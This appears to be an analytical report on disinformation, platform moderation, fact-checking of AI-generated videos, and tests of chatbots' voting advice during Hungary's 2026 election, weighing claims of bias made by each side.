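On 4 March, fifteen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to act on suspected mass disinformation on Facebook and Instagram, according to Agence Europe's *Fifteen MEPs call on European Commission to ensure "integrity"*. Four days after the vote, Liberties asked the Commission to examine Meta's leniency towards repeat offenders. Voltsichina and colleagues later called for investigations of all three companies. By early December 2026, the Commission was not known to have taken a decision against any platform over the Hungarian election.

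The Commission did act against Meta on 3 December, but over fraud. It made a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (Xinhua, *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of these advertisements used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. The Commission also said Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam advertisements, and should verify advertisers' identities.

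The weaknesses resemble those in Pest County District 5, where advertisers also hid their identity and repeatedly placed the same material. In a statement about scams, the Commission wrote, "Evidence suggests that Meta failed to learn from previous experiences", as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission*. This finding does not establish anything about Meta's conduct in Hungary.

The finding is part of proceedings the Commission opened in April 2024. According to EUbusiness, the proceedings also cover disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so the Commission could still address elections in the same case. Meta can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

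Hungary still had no working authority to enforce the TTPA during the campaign, according to Liberties, so nobody at national level could effectively pursue sponsors who failed to declare political advertisements.

### The "Facebook blockade"

Fidesz attacked the rapid response system as soon as it opened. On 18 March, the Fidesz MEP Csaba Dömötör told journalists, "After the oil blockade, here's the Facebook blockade", according to XpatLoop's *Facebook Blockade?* (2026), which carried reports by the state news agency MTI. He called the system clear interference in the election on Magyar's behalf. He said the Commission had handed censorship to activist groups and liberal media, and that platforms could expect massive fines if they refused to demote content reported by those groups and outlets.

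Dömötör was wrong about how the system works. He said that participation had become compulsory for large companies in 2015, but platforms join the code voluntarily, and the EU did not adopt the DSA until 2022. The fine of up to 6 per cent he mentioned exists, but it is for breaching the DSA, and turning down a report is not in itself a breach.

The removal data also suggest that if the system was meant to force platforms to obey, it worked badly. Google ignored all 15 reports about the government's petition, TikTok rejected the report about the 105 accounts, and Meta left more than a quarter of Political Capital's items online. None of the three is known to have been penalised for this.

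Dömötör had a stronger point about who was reporting. He named Political Capital among the participants and said the Hungarian consortium had received more than a billion forints (€2.5 million) from Brussels in recent years. Brussels Signal's *Who is behind DSA’s hunt for so-called ‘disinformation’ on Hungary?* lists EU funding for several other signatories, including Alliance4Europe. Political Capital was also a prominent critic of the government's campaign. Enforcement could become lopsided if the reporters looked mainly at one side, even if every report was justified.

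The available figures can't rule out bias, because Voltsichina and colleagues do not break the reports down by party. But more removals on the government's side would not prove bias either. Fidesz and its allies advertised far more than Tisza, so a neutral enforcer would also have removed far more of their advertisements.

Politicians could still publish a video as an ordinary post after it was taken down as an advertisement. Fidesz could more fairly have complained that EU law had contributed to a ban that hurt it more than Tisza, although Meta chose to impose the ban and the TTPA did not require it.

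Dömötör and his colleagues planned a petition asking which Hungarian groups took part and which Facebook or YouTube content they had affected. Those were reasonable questions. The system's meetings are closed, and participants publish only periodic reports afterwards, which were not yet available when NMHH wrote its own report. A public list of reported items, with the rule cited and the platform's decision, would let outsiders check for political bias and help the reporting groups answer the accusation.

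TikTok's monthly reports on covert networks, which NMHH summarises, are closer to such a list. They cover networks that TikTok removed on its own initiative and show whom each one favoured or attacked.

| Month of removal | Run from | Political direction | Accounts | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hungary | For Fidesz | 95 | 131,342 |
| December 2025 | Hungary | For Fidesz | 28 | 18,247 |
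| February 2026 | Hungary | Against Tisza | 107 | 37,070 |
| February 2026 | Ukraine | Against Orbán and other European politicians | 45 | 47,114 |
| March 2026 | Hungary | Against Tisza | 91 | 246 |
| March 2026 | Hungary | Against Fidesz | 62 | 1,452 |

Three quarters of the 428 accounts favoured Fidesz or attacked Tisza. But TikTok also removed two networks on the other side, including one run from Ukraine that attacked Orbán through accounts disguised as news outlets. These two removals are hard to reconcile with a policy of helping Magyar, but they do not prove that TikTok was even-handed, since nobody knows how many networks it missed on each side.

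Brussels Signal also reports that Meta removed posts about the war from three pro-government regional news outlets, kisalfold.hu, bama.hu and szon.hu, for breaking its community rules. The Hungarian National Media Association reacted "with shock and outrage" and accused Meta of shaping what Hungarians could see before the election. Such removals deserve an explanation, but these took place in February, before the rapid response system opened, so they don't show how it worked.

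### Vance and the American lawmakers

The American criticism began before the system opened. In early February, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report claiming that the Commission had regularly pressed platforms to restrict political speech before European elections, including those in Romania and Slovakia. The Commission called this "pure nonsense" (Nuttall, 2026, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). Dömötör cited a US Congress report in March to support his own accusation.

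Vance came to Budapest on 7 April to support Orbán. He accused "bureaucrats in Brussels" of working against the Hungarian people and spoke of "one of the worst examples" of election interference he had ever seen. His charge went well beyond social media. According to The European Conservative, he accused Brussels of trying to destroy Hungary's economy and energy independence out of hatred for Orbán, a claim that can't be tested with removal data.

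Regnier turned the accusation on the platforms. "Who is silencing political voices? It's online platforms", he said in The Kyiv Independent's *European Commission uses JD Vance attack to bring attention to social media* (2026). He defended the DSA as a democratic law backed by the member states and a large majority in the European Parliament. He also accused platforms of manipulating algorithms and boosting preferred candidates, but gave no evidence in these remarks that any platform had manipulated its algorithm in Hungary. Fidesz was making a similar claim about Facebook, which it said was favouring Magyar.

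Two letters from members of Congress followed. Chris Smith and Andy Harris wrote to von der Leyen on 9 April (Office of Representative Chris Smith, 2026). They argued that the DSA's risk categories are so broad that platforms have an incentive to restrict lawful speech, and asked how the Commission prevented this. This argument is serious, because a company that fears a large fine may remove too much without being ordered to. But Smith and Harris also wrote that Hungarian officials and commentators had "demonstrated" discrimination against pro-government views, and did not name any post, account or decision.

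Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, signed the second letter with Smith a day later. It was more cautious about Hungary. "Public reporting indicates that the European Commission may be engaged in similar activities", they wrote, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US lawmakers allege European Commission interference, censorship ahead of Hungary election* (2026). They urged the Commission to stop using the DSA as a weapon. After the vote, EDMO replied that civil society groups can only flag content to platforms, which alone are responsible for their decisions. EDMO participates in the system and is not neutral, but the code's rules support it on this point.

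The fear that platforms remove too much is hard to test without knowing what lawful content they took down on their own initiative. Cases of too little removal are much easier to find in the Hungarian evidence. The proceedings against Meta do not fit the theory well either, because the Commission is examining, among other things, whether Meta wrongly makes political content less visible, which is what Orbán's supporters complained about.

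### Did Facebook favour Magyar?

On 18 March the commentator Mario Nawfal wrote on X that Facebook was restricting Viktor Orbán's posts. He linked this to a Tisza politician's call for supporters to report the posts in large numbers. The pro-government newspaper Mandiner repeated the claim and identified the politician as Dóra Dávid, a Tisza MEP and former legal adviser at Meta. On 29 March Balázs Orbán said that some users had been unable to like Fidesz content for several days.

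*Pro-Orbán actors accuse Meta of interference in Hungarian elections* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Euronews' fact-checkers found no valid evidence for any of these claims. Meta told them that there were "no restrictions on the [Hungarian] Prime Minister's accounts" and that it had removed none of his posts. Dávid did ask followers to report "lying, false, misleading, and hateful posts" from Fidesz and those close to it, and showed them how, but that was in November 2025, four months before the alleged restrictions. Meta says it can detect coordinated abuse of its reporting tools.

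Others accused Oskar Braszczyński, a Meta official responsible for Central and Eastern Europe, of suppressing Orbán's posts. They pointed to his support for Ukraine and LGBT rights on his own Facebook profile, but those opinions do not show that Meta's algorithm suppressed the posts. Philip Pilkington, a visiting fellow at a college close to Orbán, attributed the accusation to a senior government source but could give no details.

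The most detailed case came from MCC Brussels (2026), the Brussels branch of the same college. It compared the two leaders on Facebook in the last week of March:

| | Magyar | Orbán |
|---|---|---|
| Video views | about 2.02 million | about 1.95 million |
| Interactions | about 825,000 | about 267,000 |
| Interactions per 100 views | 40.9 | 13.7 |

MCC Brussels argued that differences in content or enthusiasm were unlikely to explain a gap this large. However, an algorithm favours a politician by showing his posts to more people, and the two men's videos had almost the same number of views. The gap was in what people did after seeing them. The simplest explanation is that Magyar's audience was more enthusiastic, as one would expect of a challenger leading in the polls.

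MCC Brussels also pointed out that Magyar's engagement rate of 4.5 per cent was 30 times a common Facebook benchmark. It did not give Orbán's rate, so the comparison does not show whether Magyar was unusual among party leaders during a campaign. It described a "shift" that coincided with the opening of the rapid response system, but its figures cover only one week, and showing a shift would also require figures from before 16 March.

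Another argument was that Orbán used a Facebook page for politicians, while Magyar used a personal profile, which MCC Brussels said was free of some restrictions. Meta denied that its algorithms distinguish between the two, according to Babel's *Orbanʼs government accuses Facebook of influencing Hungaryʼs parliamentary elections*. Outsiders cannot verify this denial because they cannot see how Facebook ranks posts.

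One of MCC Brussels' findings remains unexplained. Between 26 and 28 March, it found that 6,509 of 6,607 posts by the 106 Fidesz candidates had comments visible to the pages' administrators but not to ordinary users. It found nothing similar on Tisza's pages. If the observation is correct, Facebook was treating these comments differently, whether deliberately or through a fault.

One possible cause is a spam filter. Many similar comments from members of Fidesz's online activist groups could have triggered automatic limits, which might also explain why some users could not like posts. Nobody has confirmed this, and Meta could settle the matter by publishing the reason. Whatever the cause, hiding comments would have affected the discussion under a post more directly than how many people saw it.

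Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people as Fidesz politicians, who posted twice as much, according to Political Capital. Those figures alone do not show whether Tisza was more popular or was favoured by an algorithm. The loss of advertising may also explain Fidesz's weaker reach. Its online groups do not seem to have made up for that loss, since engagement on their posts was not very high, as a Lakmusz journalist told Euronews.

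MCC Brussels conceded that the patterns it had found were not "direct evidence of algorithmic favouritism". In The European Conservative, a writer who had voted for Orbán still claimed after the election that Facebook had systematically demoted conservative content, but accepted that neither Meta nor the EU alone could have swung the result. The writer also mentions a more tangible restriction, Meta's repeated deletion of the profile of the leader of the radical right party Mi Hazánk. The party announced that it would sue Meta.

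## What fact-checkers did

Lakmusz mainly checked what politicians, parties and anonymous pages told the public, though it also reported posts to platforms during the campaign. According to Budapest Business Journal's *EU-Funded Fact-Checking Website in Hungary Launches* (2022), Lakmusz started in January 2022 as Hungary's first fact-checking site, with EU funding for an initial 15 months. The news agency AFP, Facebook's main partner against disinformation in Hungary, trained Lakmusz's journalists.

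AFP and Lakmusz now both belong to EDMO's Hungarian hub, HDMO. According to Political Capital's *Fact-checks, disinformation-related research and e-learning materials*, they check claims for the hub, Political Capital and Mérték Media Monitor research how disinformation spreads, and the Idea Foundation trains the public. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking company with a Hungarian edition, also covered the election.

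### Choosing what to check

Lakmusz checked long speeches and party programmes as well as social media. Its weekly digest in mid-February covered speeches by Orbán and Magyar. Orbán claimed that Fidesz's family policy had led to 200,000 more births, which Lakmusz found highly misleading. Magyar said that starving Filipino guest workers had eaten ducks and goldfish from the zoo, and later said the animals had come from a lake in front of it. The people who maintain the lake told Lakmusz that they had noticed no missing animals and had never put goldfish in it.

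Fact-checkers also examined Tisza's written claims. According to EDMO's brief, the party's programme falsely presented price statistics as if some products had become 15 to 24 times more expensive between 2010 and 2025. In March, Magyar wrote that Hungarians were paying 200 forints more tax on a litre of petrol than in 2010. Lakmusz put the increase at roughly 100 forints.

Lead Stories often picked up rumours in English on X. On 7 April, five days before the vote, an account there posted a supposed Sky News report that Magyar was leaving the race (Payne, *Fact Check*, 2026). Someone had used the same trick against Catherine Connolly in Ireland. On 8 April, another post cited a tell-all book by Magyar's former wife that accused him of cooking a live puppy in a microwave.

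### Proving that something is fake

The original recording is usually the best proof of what a speaker said. A video with a stolen Euronews logo had Magyar calling Donald Trump "a senile grandpa" at a rally. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that its makers had used pictures from a real rally without the original sound, and that Magyar never said those words in the full recording.

No recording could refute the puppy story, because it relied on a book that apparently does not exist. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) instead looked at the website where the story began. Somebody had registered the site anonymously a few days earlier, without valid contact information. That does not strictly prove there is no book, but it leaves no reason to believe there is one.

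Fact-checkers can search for an older version of a still picture. AAP FactCheck, an Australian service, ran a reverse image search on a picture of a kebab stall at Budapest's Great Market Hall and found that it was an altered version of a genuine photograph on Wikipedia. The altered picture had garbled lettering on the stall, distorted vehicles in the background, and brickwork around the windows that did not match the building on Google Street View. Garbled letters will become less useful as a clue as image generators improve, but comparing a picture with the actual building will still work.

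### The cardboard Orbán from start to finish

The altered video of Magyar smashing a cardboard figure of Orbán is a good case to study because the evidence is still publicly available. Telex, a general news site rather than a specialist fact-checker, published the most detailed account.

The Fidesz parliamentary group posted the video on 13 October 2025. It showed Magyar attacking the figure near the edge of a stage, and then two people discussing his behaviour. Fact-checkers first had to establish where the footage came from. The two people were Balázs Németh, the group's spokesman, and a guest on his daily talk show, so a longer version existed. In that version, Németh announced with a smile that he was about to play an AI-generated video.

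Telex traced the scene to a genuine recording of a rally where Magyar had brought a life-sized cardboard Orbán on stage. Someone had added the AI-generated attack to that recording. Saying only "this never happened" would have been too sweeping, because viewers could have found real pictures of Magyar with the figure and concluded that the fact-checkers were wrong.

Telex then compared the programme with the excerpt and found that the parliamentary group had cut the announcement. The edit is strong evidence of intent to mislead, since the group's spokesman had told the audience the truth a few days earlier. Telex sent Fidesz questions but had received no substantive reply when it published.

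The fact-checkers didn't need AI-detection software for any of this, but they were lucky that Németh announced the trick on air. Otherwise, Telex would have had to find a recording of the right rally and show that the attack was missing from it.

Telex's English article appeared on 20 October, a week after the post. People who watched the video on the parliamentary group's page had no particular reason to see an article on an independent news site, so even a conclusive check may not have reached most of them.

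### Why Lakmusz left the best-known videos alone

Lakmusz did not fact-check the film of the soldier's execution or von der Leyen's call on the red telephone. According to EDMO, it reasoned that people could easily recognise such scenes as AI-generated, even allowing for differences in how much they know about the technology.

This was a judgement about the audience, and Lakmusz did not test it on viewers. Demény and colleagues report that in Political Capital's survey, 37 per cent of people who had come across manipulated or AI-generated videos said they had at some point taken one for real. The figure does not show which videos had fooled them, so we cannot use it to judge whether Lakmusz was wrong about these two. Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026) claims that many citizens could not tell AI images from real ones. But its main example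 is the tax plan falsely attributed to Tisza, on which the government held a national consultation. People could believe the plan was Tisza's without mistaking any AI video for a real recording.

Fact-checkers did not answer the film's political message, at least in connection with the film. That message rested on the claims that the West was about to send troops to Ukraine and that Magyar would do as Brussels wished. Lakmusz did check statements that Fidesz used to support both claims. On 16 February it showed that a speech by Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, had been edited so that he seemed to promise troops immediately. On 24 March it examined the claim that Manfred Weber had "admitted" in a speech to fighting for Ukraine on the front line alongside Magyar. Weber had mentioned Magyar later in the speech, when talking about the fight against right-wing populism.

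A viewer of the film would have had to find both articles and work out the connection. Lakmusz could have published a short piece about the film that left aside whether the soldier was real and set out what Tisza had said about sending troops, what Rutte and Weber had actually said, and which part of the argument was a prediction that nobody could check. That would have been more useful than a "false" verdict or no check.

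If Demény and colleagues are right that vivid images keep their influence after people learn they are false, recognising a video as AI does not protect the viewer. That would be another reason to worry about leaving such videos alone, but it would also weaken the case for fact-checking them, because a verdict of "AI-generated" is just another warning.

### Looking for the people behind the videos

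Fact-checkers cannot compare an invented scene with an original, but they can investigate who made it and who paid to advertise it. Lakmusz put much of its effort into those questions. It traced the advertisements for the anonymous war films in the justice minister's constituency, estimated what NEM was spending after Meta's ban, and counted advertisements that Fidesz candidates placed on their own pages.

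Lakmusz also mapped a network of nearly one hundred Facebook profiles that looked like those of ordinary people. Between posts about relationships, jokes with friends and family photographs, they produced and circulated pro-government material. Forty-nine of them belonged to a public Facebook group supporting Orbán's Warriors' Club. Lakmusz published a table of the profiles so readers could check the findings.

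In February Lakmusz reported that NMHH, the media authority, had favoured its own people when deciding who could report illegal content to platforms.

These investigations could reveal more than a "true" or "false" verdict could, such as who a page was targeting and how often Meta had let it advertise. But they often did not identify who was responsible. Lakmusz, for example, never found out who ran "Not our war".

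EDMO published Lakmusz's weekly digests in English, so foreign readers could follow the campaign. The digests covered AI videos alongside misleading statistics and edited speeches, and a regular reader would have learned that AI was only part of the problem.

It is hard to separate the effect of training from what people learned by seeing the videos. In Lakmusz's *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026), Ágnes Urbán, director of Mérték Media Monitor, called the campaign one of the world's most exciting media education projects. Her 82-year-old mother had asked what AI was. On this account, Fidesz itself helped teach people about AI by starting in the autumn with crude images, such as one of Weber leading Magyar on a leash.

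### When the forgers write to the fact-checkers

In March, the monitoring group Bot Blocker identified five videos about Hungary from Matryoshka, a pro-Russian operation that uses the logos of well-known media. The investigative site The Insider described the videos but did not say where they had appeared or how far they had spread. Lakmusz then received emails linking to X posts with the same five videos. Lakmusz wrote in *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated* that Matryoshka had probably sent the emails itself.

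The likely purpose was to get fact-checkers to publicise the fakes. A story that hardly any Hungarians had seen could reach more of them through an article refuting it, and a wave of such articles would make the operation look influential to whoever was paying for it. Sending the links also takes the operators almost no effort, and every check uses up a journalist's time.

Lakmusz first checked whether the stories had reached a Hungarian audience and found that they had not, as Bot Blocker had already concluded. The weekly digest therefore reported on the operation without retelling the five stories. Its headline was that if this was Russian interference, "it doesn't seem all that scary so far".

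That was a sensible compromise. Readers learned that the operation existed and how to recognise it, and the false claims got little extra attention. The compromise would have been riskier if Lakmusz had misjudged how far the claims had spread, for example because a story was circulating in private messages that outsiders could not see.

Fülöp and Teczár later made a broader case for this approach. They asked whether exaggerating Russian disinformation helps it, as leaked emails from the Social Design Agency had suggested in 2024, and proposed pointing out how limited and sometimes ridiculous it is. Urbán put more weight on warnings and, in the Lakmusz interview, credited experts, above all András Rácz, with describing possible Russian operations before they happened. Magyar also warned supporters about coming smears. The two approaches are compatible as long as a warning describes the method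 without making the people using it seem all-powerful.

### A Russian fact-checking network

Four days after the election, Russia's state news agency TASS published *Analysis shows active use of AI-generated content for voter manipulation in Hungary* (2026), which presented the findings of the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN). TASS and ANO Dialog Regions, a Russian organisation with close ties to the state, are two of the network's founders. The GFCN has no connection to the similarly named International Fact-Checking Network, which accredits services such as AAP FactCheck.

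The GFCN agreed with Lead Stories on individual fakes, rejecting both the Euronews video and the Sky News report of Magyar's withdrawal. It added that a woman's voice read the invented quotations over footage of Magyar's 22 March speech. It also said that Magyar had used a word for "grandfather" only once, 50 minutes in, while talking about social policy. It reported that the counterfeit website was registered on 20 March. If that is correct, the forgers set up the site two days before the speech.

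The choice of cases could give readers the wrong idea of who used AI in the campaign, even if every GFCN verdict is correct. TASS reports the network's conclusion that manipulation came "from across the political spectrum", but names only one Hungarian publisher, Ellenszél, the opposition outlet with the fake interviews about voting from abroad. It mentions no video by Fidesz or NEM, whose videos accounted for nearly all the plays in the catalogue by Demény and colleagues. It also doesn't say who was behind the Euronews forgery, which researchers link to the Russian group Storm-1516.

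### Measuring fact-checking by something other than the result

Fülöp and Teczár argue against judging fact-checking by who wins an election, though people tend to say it has failed when a politician who spreads more falsehoods wins and worked when that politician loses. In their view, fact-checkers should give voters reliable information and help them judge suspicious claims, however they then vote. A voter who learns that Tisza had no plan for conscription and still votes for Fidesz has been well served. Fülöp and Teczár also want funders to support this work continuously instead of concentrating on elections.

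Their argument rules out a bad measure but does not offer a better one. A useful test would first measure how many of the people who saw a false claim also saw the check. It would then compare them with similar people who saw only the claim, asking both groups some days later whether they believed it. If a check reaches one in twenty of the people who were deceived and convinces half of those it reaches, it corrects 2.5 per cent of them, so a less convincing check could do more good if it reached more people.

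The test should also include genuine recordings, because training that taught people to doubt everything would look successful if the test used only fakes. According to research cited by Demény and colleagues, making people more aware of deepfakes does not necessarily help them spot one and often makes them more sceptical of all media.

There are no public figures for Hungary on how many people read the fact-checks, or how many of those readers had seen the original claims. Much of the likely audience was already critical of the government. Lakmusz's articles also appear on 444.hu, a mainstream liberal news site. In *„Értelmezni se tudom, mi az a liberális tényellenőr”* (roughly, "I can't even make sense of what a liberal fact-checker is"), Német (2023) analysed 2,546 Facebook comments on these articles to find out how well Hungarians accepted fact-checking.

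Lakmusz (2026) acknowledges that misinformation spreads as entertaining videos and images, while fact-checks are often still long texts that compete poorly on a phone. In March 2026, Lakmusz joined FACTory, an 18-month EU-funded project with fact-checkers from Germany, Poland, Lithuania and Romania. The partners will try out formats for TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and messaging apps. The project began too late to make much difference to the April vote.

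Fact-checks can also be judged by whether they stop the people making a claim from repeating it. They did not in the case of the conscription quotation. Lakmusz published the politician's full sentence on 15 October 2025, two days after the youth wing of Fidesz launched its petition. NEM's AI video and the government's pamphlet for pensioners both used the shortened version after that.

Fact-checkers kept working after the election, as Fülöp and Teczár had argued they should. Within two weeks Euronews was checking old clips of Magyar that people had posted out of context. On 19 October 2026 Magyar, by then prime minister, told parliament that about 2.5 million people would pay less tax, but a slip of the tongue made it sound like an increase. Social media users clipped those few seconds and shared them as an announcement of higher taxes. The recording was genuine, so a check for AI would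 have found nothing wrong with it. Lead Stories' *Tényellenőrzés* (2026) published the correction eight days later.

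## What chatbots told voters

People could also get misleading political information by asking a chatbot how to vote, even if no one was trying to mislead them. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), published five days before the election, gives preliminary results from a test of ChatGPT and Gemini. The full study followed in July.

### Five fictional voters

The researchers created one fictional voter for each party with a national list: Fidesz, Tisza, the Democratic Coalition, Mi Hazánk and the satirical party MKKP. Each voter held exactly one party's positions, which the researchers took from a draft questionnaire for Voksmonitor, a Hungarian website that asks people about policies and shows which party agrees with them most.

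The researchers gave these views to the free versions of ChatGPT on 23 March and Gemini on 24 March. One prompt asked whom to vote for, and the other asked what percentage of the views matched each party. They ran each prompt ten times per voter on each chatbot, using a new session with Hungarian settings each time. With five voters, this produced 200 answers, which two people classified independently.

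An advantage of this design is that it has a right answer. A voting-advice site typically counts the questions on which a voter and a party agree, so someone who agrees with a party on 24 of 30 questions gets a match of 80 per cent. Someone who agrees with Tisza on everything gets 100 per cent, however the questions are weighted. Tactical voting would not have changed the advice either, because Tisza was the only opposition party with a realistic chance of beating Fidesz.

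### Results for Tisza and Fidesz voters

The April report focuses on the two main parties. The researchers asked chatbots whom to vote for, and the table shows the results as the number of answers out of ten.

| Fictional voter | Chatbot | Voter's own party came first | Answer mentioned Tisza | Answer mentioned parties that were not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | ChatGPT | 0 | 2 | 10 |
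| Tisza | Gemini | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Fidesz | ChatGPT | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Fidesz | Gemini | 10 | 5 | 9 |

ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza voter. It also mentioned Momentum, an opposition party that was not running. The Democratic Coalition won no seats, so anyone who voted for it on ChatGPT's advice would have wasted their list vote.

Across the full study, 96 per cent of answers mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot, according to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*. These mentions were not always recommendations, and Gemini's answers to the Fidesz voter referred to such parties only in passing.

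Press reports in July gave ChatGPT a slightly better score for the Tisza voter than the April report had. Marton (2026) reports in *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk* that ChatGPT identified the party in at most one of ten attempts, and GMX also puts the failure rate at 90 per cent. The difference is a single answer, which the researchers may have classified differently in the full study.

With only ten answers per voter, one answer matters. If a chatbot were equally good at recognising both parties, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed:

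- ChatGPT, 0 against 5 correct answers: about 3 per cent
- ChatGPT, 1 against 5 correct answers: about 14 per cent
- Gemini, 1 against 10 correct answers: about 0.01 per cent

The headlines were mostly about ChatGPT, but on this prompt the evidence of unequal treatment is much stronger for Gemini.

The evidence against ChatGPT comes more from the second prompt, which asked for percentages. The next table shows how often each chatbot gave each party any score.

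| Party | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | 90% | 95% |
| Democratic Coalition | 90% | 100% |
| Mi Hazánk | 70% | 45% |
| MKKP | 5% | 40% |
| Tisza | 0% | 90% |

ChatGPT never gave a score for the party leading the polls, even for a voter who should have matched it 100 per cent. The scores it did give were unstable. It put the Fidesz voter's match with MSZP, the Hungarian Socialist Party, at 25–35 per cent in one answer and 60–70 per cent in another. Gemini sometimes placed almost all opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz voter, despite large ideological differences among those parties.

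Both chatbots often began by saying they could not tell people how to vote or calculate an exact match, then did much the same thing anyway. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Liberties' own summary of the full study, Simon suggests these warnings may have made the answers seem more trustworthy. That is plausible, but the study had no human participants, so it could not measure trust.

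### Why the chatbots missed Tisza

According to GMX, the full report suggests several possible causes: gaps in the training data, moderation systems, limited language processing, and Tisza's rapid rise after 2024. Rónay's *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) also emphasises the age of the data. Fidesz had some fifteen years of government communication, press coverage and analysis behind it, while Tisza had far less. Liberties recorded the chatbots' answers but did not test any of these explanations.

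Old training data would explain why ChatGPT hardly mentioned Tisza to either voter and suggested parties that had mattered in earlier elections. But ChatGPT can search the web, and almost any recent news story about the election would have named Tisza as the main challenger. The April report does not say whether ChatGPT did not search or made poor use of what it found.

This explanation works less well for Gemini, which gave Tisza a score in 90 per cent of its answers and so clearly had some information about the party, though it may have lacked details of its policies. Voksmonitor had not yet opened to the public, so neither chatbot could have looked up the answers there. Much of what pro-government media had published about Tisza's plans was also false, including the fabricated 600-page programme, and some of it could have affected the answers.

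Another possible cause, unrelated to Tisza's age, is that several opposition parties held similar positions on many questions, so a list of Tisza's views could also describe one of the others. Fewer parties held positions close to those of Fidesz. A chatbot that compared positions only roughly would then identify a Fidesz voter more easily, even if it had equally good information about every party.

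Moderation is a weaker explanation. If Google had blocked Gemini from giving voting advice, the block should have applied to both voters, but Gemini explicitly recommended Fidesz to the Fidesz voter.

A follow-up study could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If ChatGPT recognised the Tisza voter once the prompt listed the five parties on the ballot, it had mainly lacked an up-to-date list. If it also needed each party's programme, it had lacked information about policies. Translating the prompt into English would show whether the language was the problem. The fictional Democratic Coalition voter is also useful, because that party is well established but has positions similar to those of other opposition parties.

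### Were the chatbots biased towards Orbán?

In July itmania.hu's *Tanulmány* (2026) reported the study under a headline attributing "pro-Orbán bias" to an AI. Rónay's headline said that AI had steered Hungarians towards Orbán, but Rónay rejects that reading in the article and argues that the chatbots were relying on an outdated picture of politics.

The results support the article rather than the headlines. ChatGPT mainly recommended the Democratic Coalition and Momentum to the Tisza voter, and both parties opposed Orbán. A system biased towards Orbán would more likely have suggested Fidesz. Recommending Fidesz to someone who agrees with it on everything is correct. A chatbot that recognises an old party more easily than a new one would produce the same pattern without any political preference.

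The advice could still have helped Fidesz. Each voter who moved from Tisza to the Democratic Coalition would have cut Tisza's lead over Fidesz by one vote, half as much as a voter who moved directly to Fidesz. In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, a Liberties article from the week of the election, Arning (2026) says that the chatbots "do end up favouring the ruling party" but finds no indication that this was deliberate. That fairly describes the likely effect, as long as "favouring" does not imply a preference.

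Tests in other countries also found that chatbots favoured some parties, though not always for reasons that would apply to Hungary. Euronews reported that the Dutch data protection authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. Liberties used one per party. More than half of the chatbots' suggestions were for the same two parties, including the far-right Freedom Party, according to AFP's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). The chatbots tended to direct people either to the left or to the far right, a pattern that is hard to explain with a single political leaning.

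In Spain, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia asked chatbots more than 1,200 questions based on voters' concerns, such as unemployment. The governing centre-left party, PSOE, received the most recommendations on every platform, according to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*. PSOE and Fidesz are on opposite sides of politics, but both were in power, so familiarity could partly explain both results. Familiarity was not enough on its own in Spain, where the conservative Partido Popular appeared in more answers than PSOE but received fewer recommendations. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots also tended to favour certain Danish parties.

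An American study shows that AI models can have political leanings. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the research studio Convovo had two models choose a candidate in almost 500 races for the 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. Both parties are old and thoroughly documented, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain these leanings. Therefore, although the Liberties study's results can be explained without a preference for Orbán, they do not show that ChatGPT and Gemini were neutral about Hungarian politics.

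### Lakmusz's leading questions

A few days before the vote, the fact-checkers at Lakmusz ran their own test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok. They did not use complete political profiles. Instead, they built the two main parties' campaign claims into their questions. One asked which party to choose to stop Brussels from abolishing pensioners' 13th and 14th monthly payments, which assumes that Brussels was planning to do so. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports how often the chatbots repeated inaccurate parts of these claims:

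| Chatbot | Errors from Fidesz's claims | Errors from Tisza's claims |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 1 answer |
| Gemini | Half of answers | 1 answer |
| Copilot | None | 5 answers |
| Grok | 5 of 8 answers | 1 answer |

Gemini and Grok repeated more errors from Fidesz's claims than from Tisza's, but Copilot repeated errors only from Tisza's. A general bias towards Orbán would not produce that pattern. With so few questions, the results could also depend heavily on which claims Lakmusz chose and how obviously false each one was.

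ChatGPT did best in this test, although it had almost completely overlooked Tisza in the other. The two tests measure different skills, since a chatbot can reject a false claim about pensions without having a current list of parties. Ordinary voters are also probably more likely to type questions like Lakmusz's than a long list of policy positions.

### How many voters might have asked

Arning acknowledges that nobody knows how many people use chatbots for political advice. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) gives figures for two other countries. Before local elections in the United Kingdom in May 2026, nearly 5 per cent of voters had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote, and one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so in October 2025.

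If 5 per cent of Hungarian voters (about 320,000 people) had done the same, and they had been typical of the electorate, about 170,000 of them would have been Tisza supporters. Even if all 170,000 had switched to the Democratic Coalition, Tisza's lead of 928,000 list votes would have shrunk by less than a fifth. The real effect must have been much smaller, since many people would have ignored advice to switch parties. Liberties does not claim that chatbots affected the result, but it warns that poor advice could matter more in a close election.

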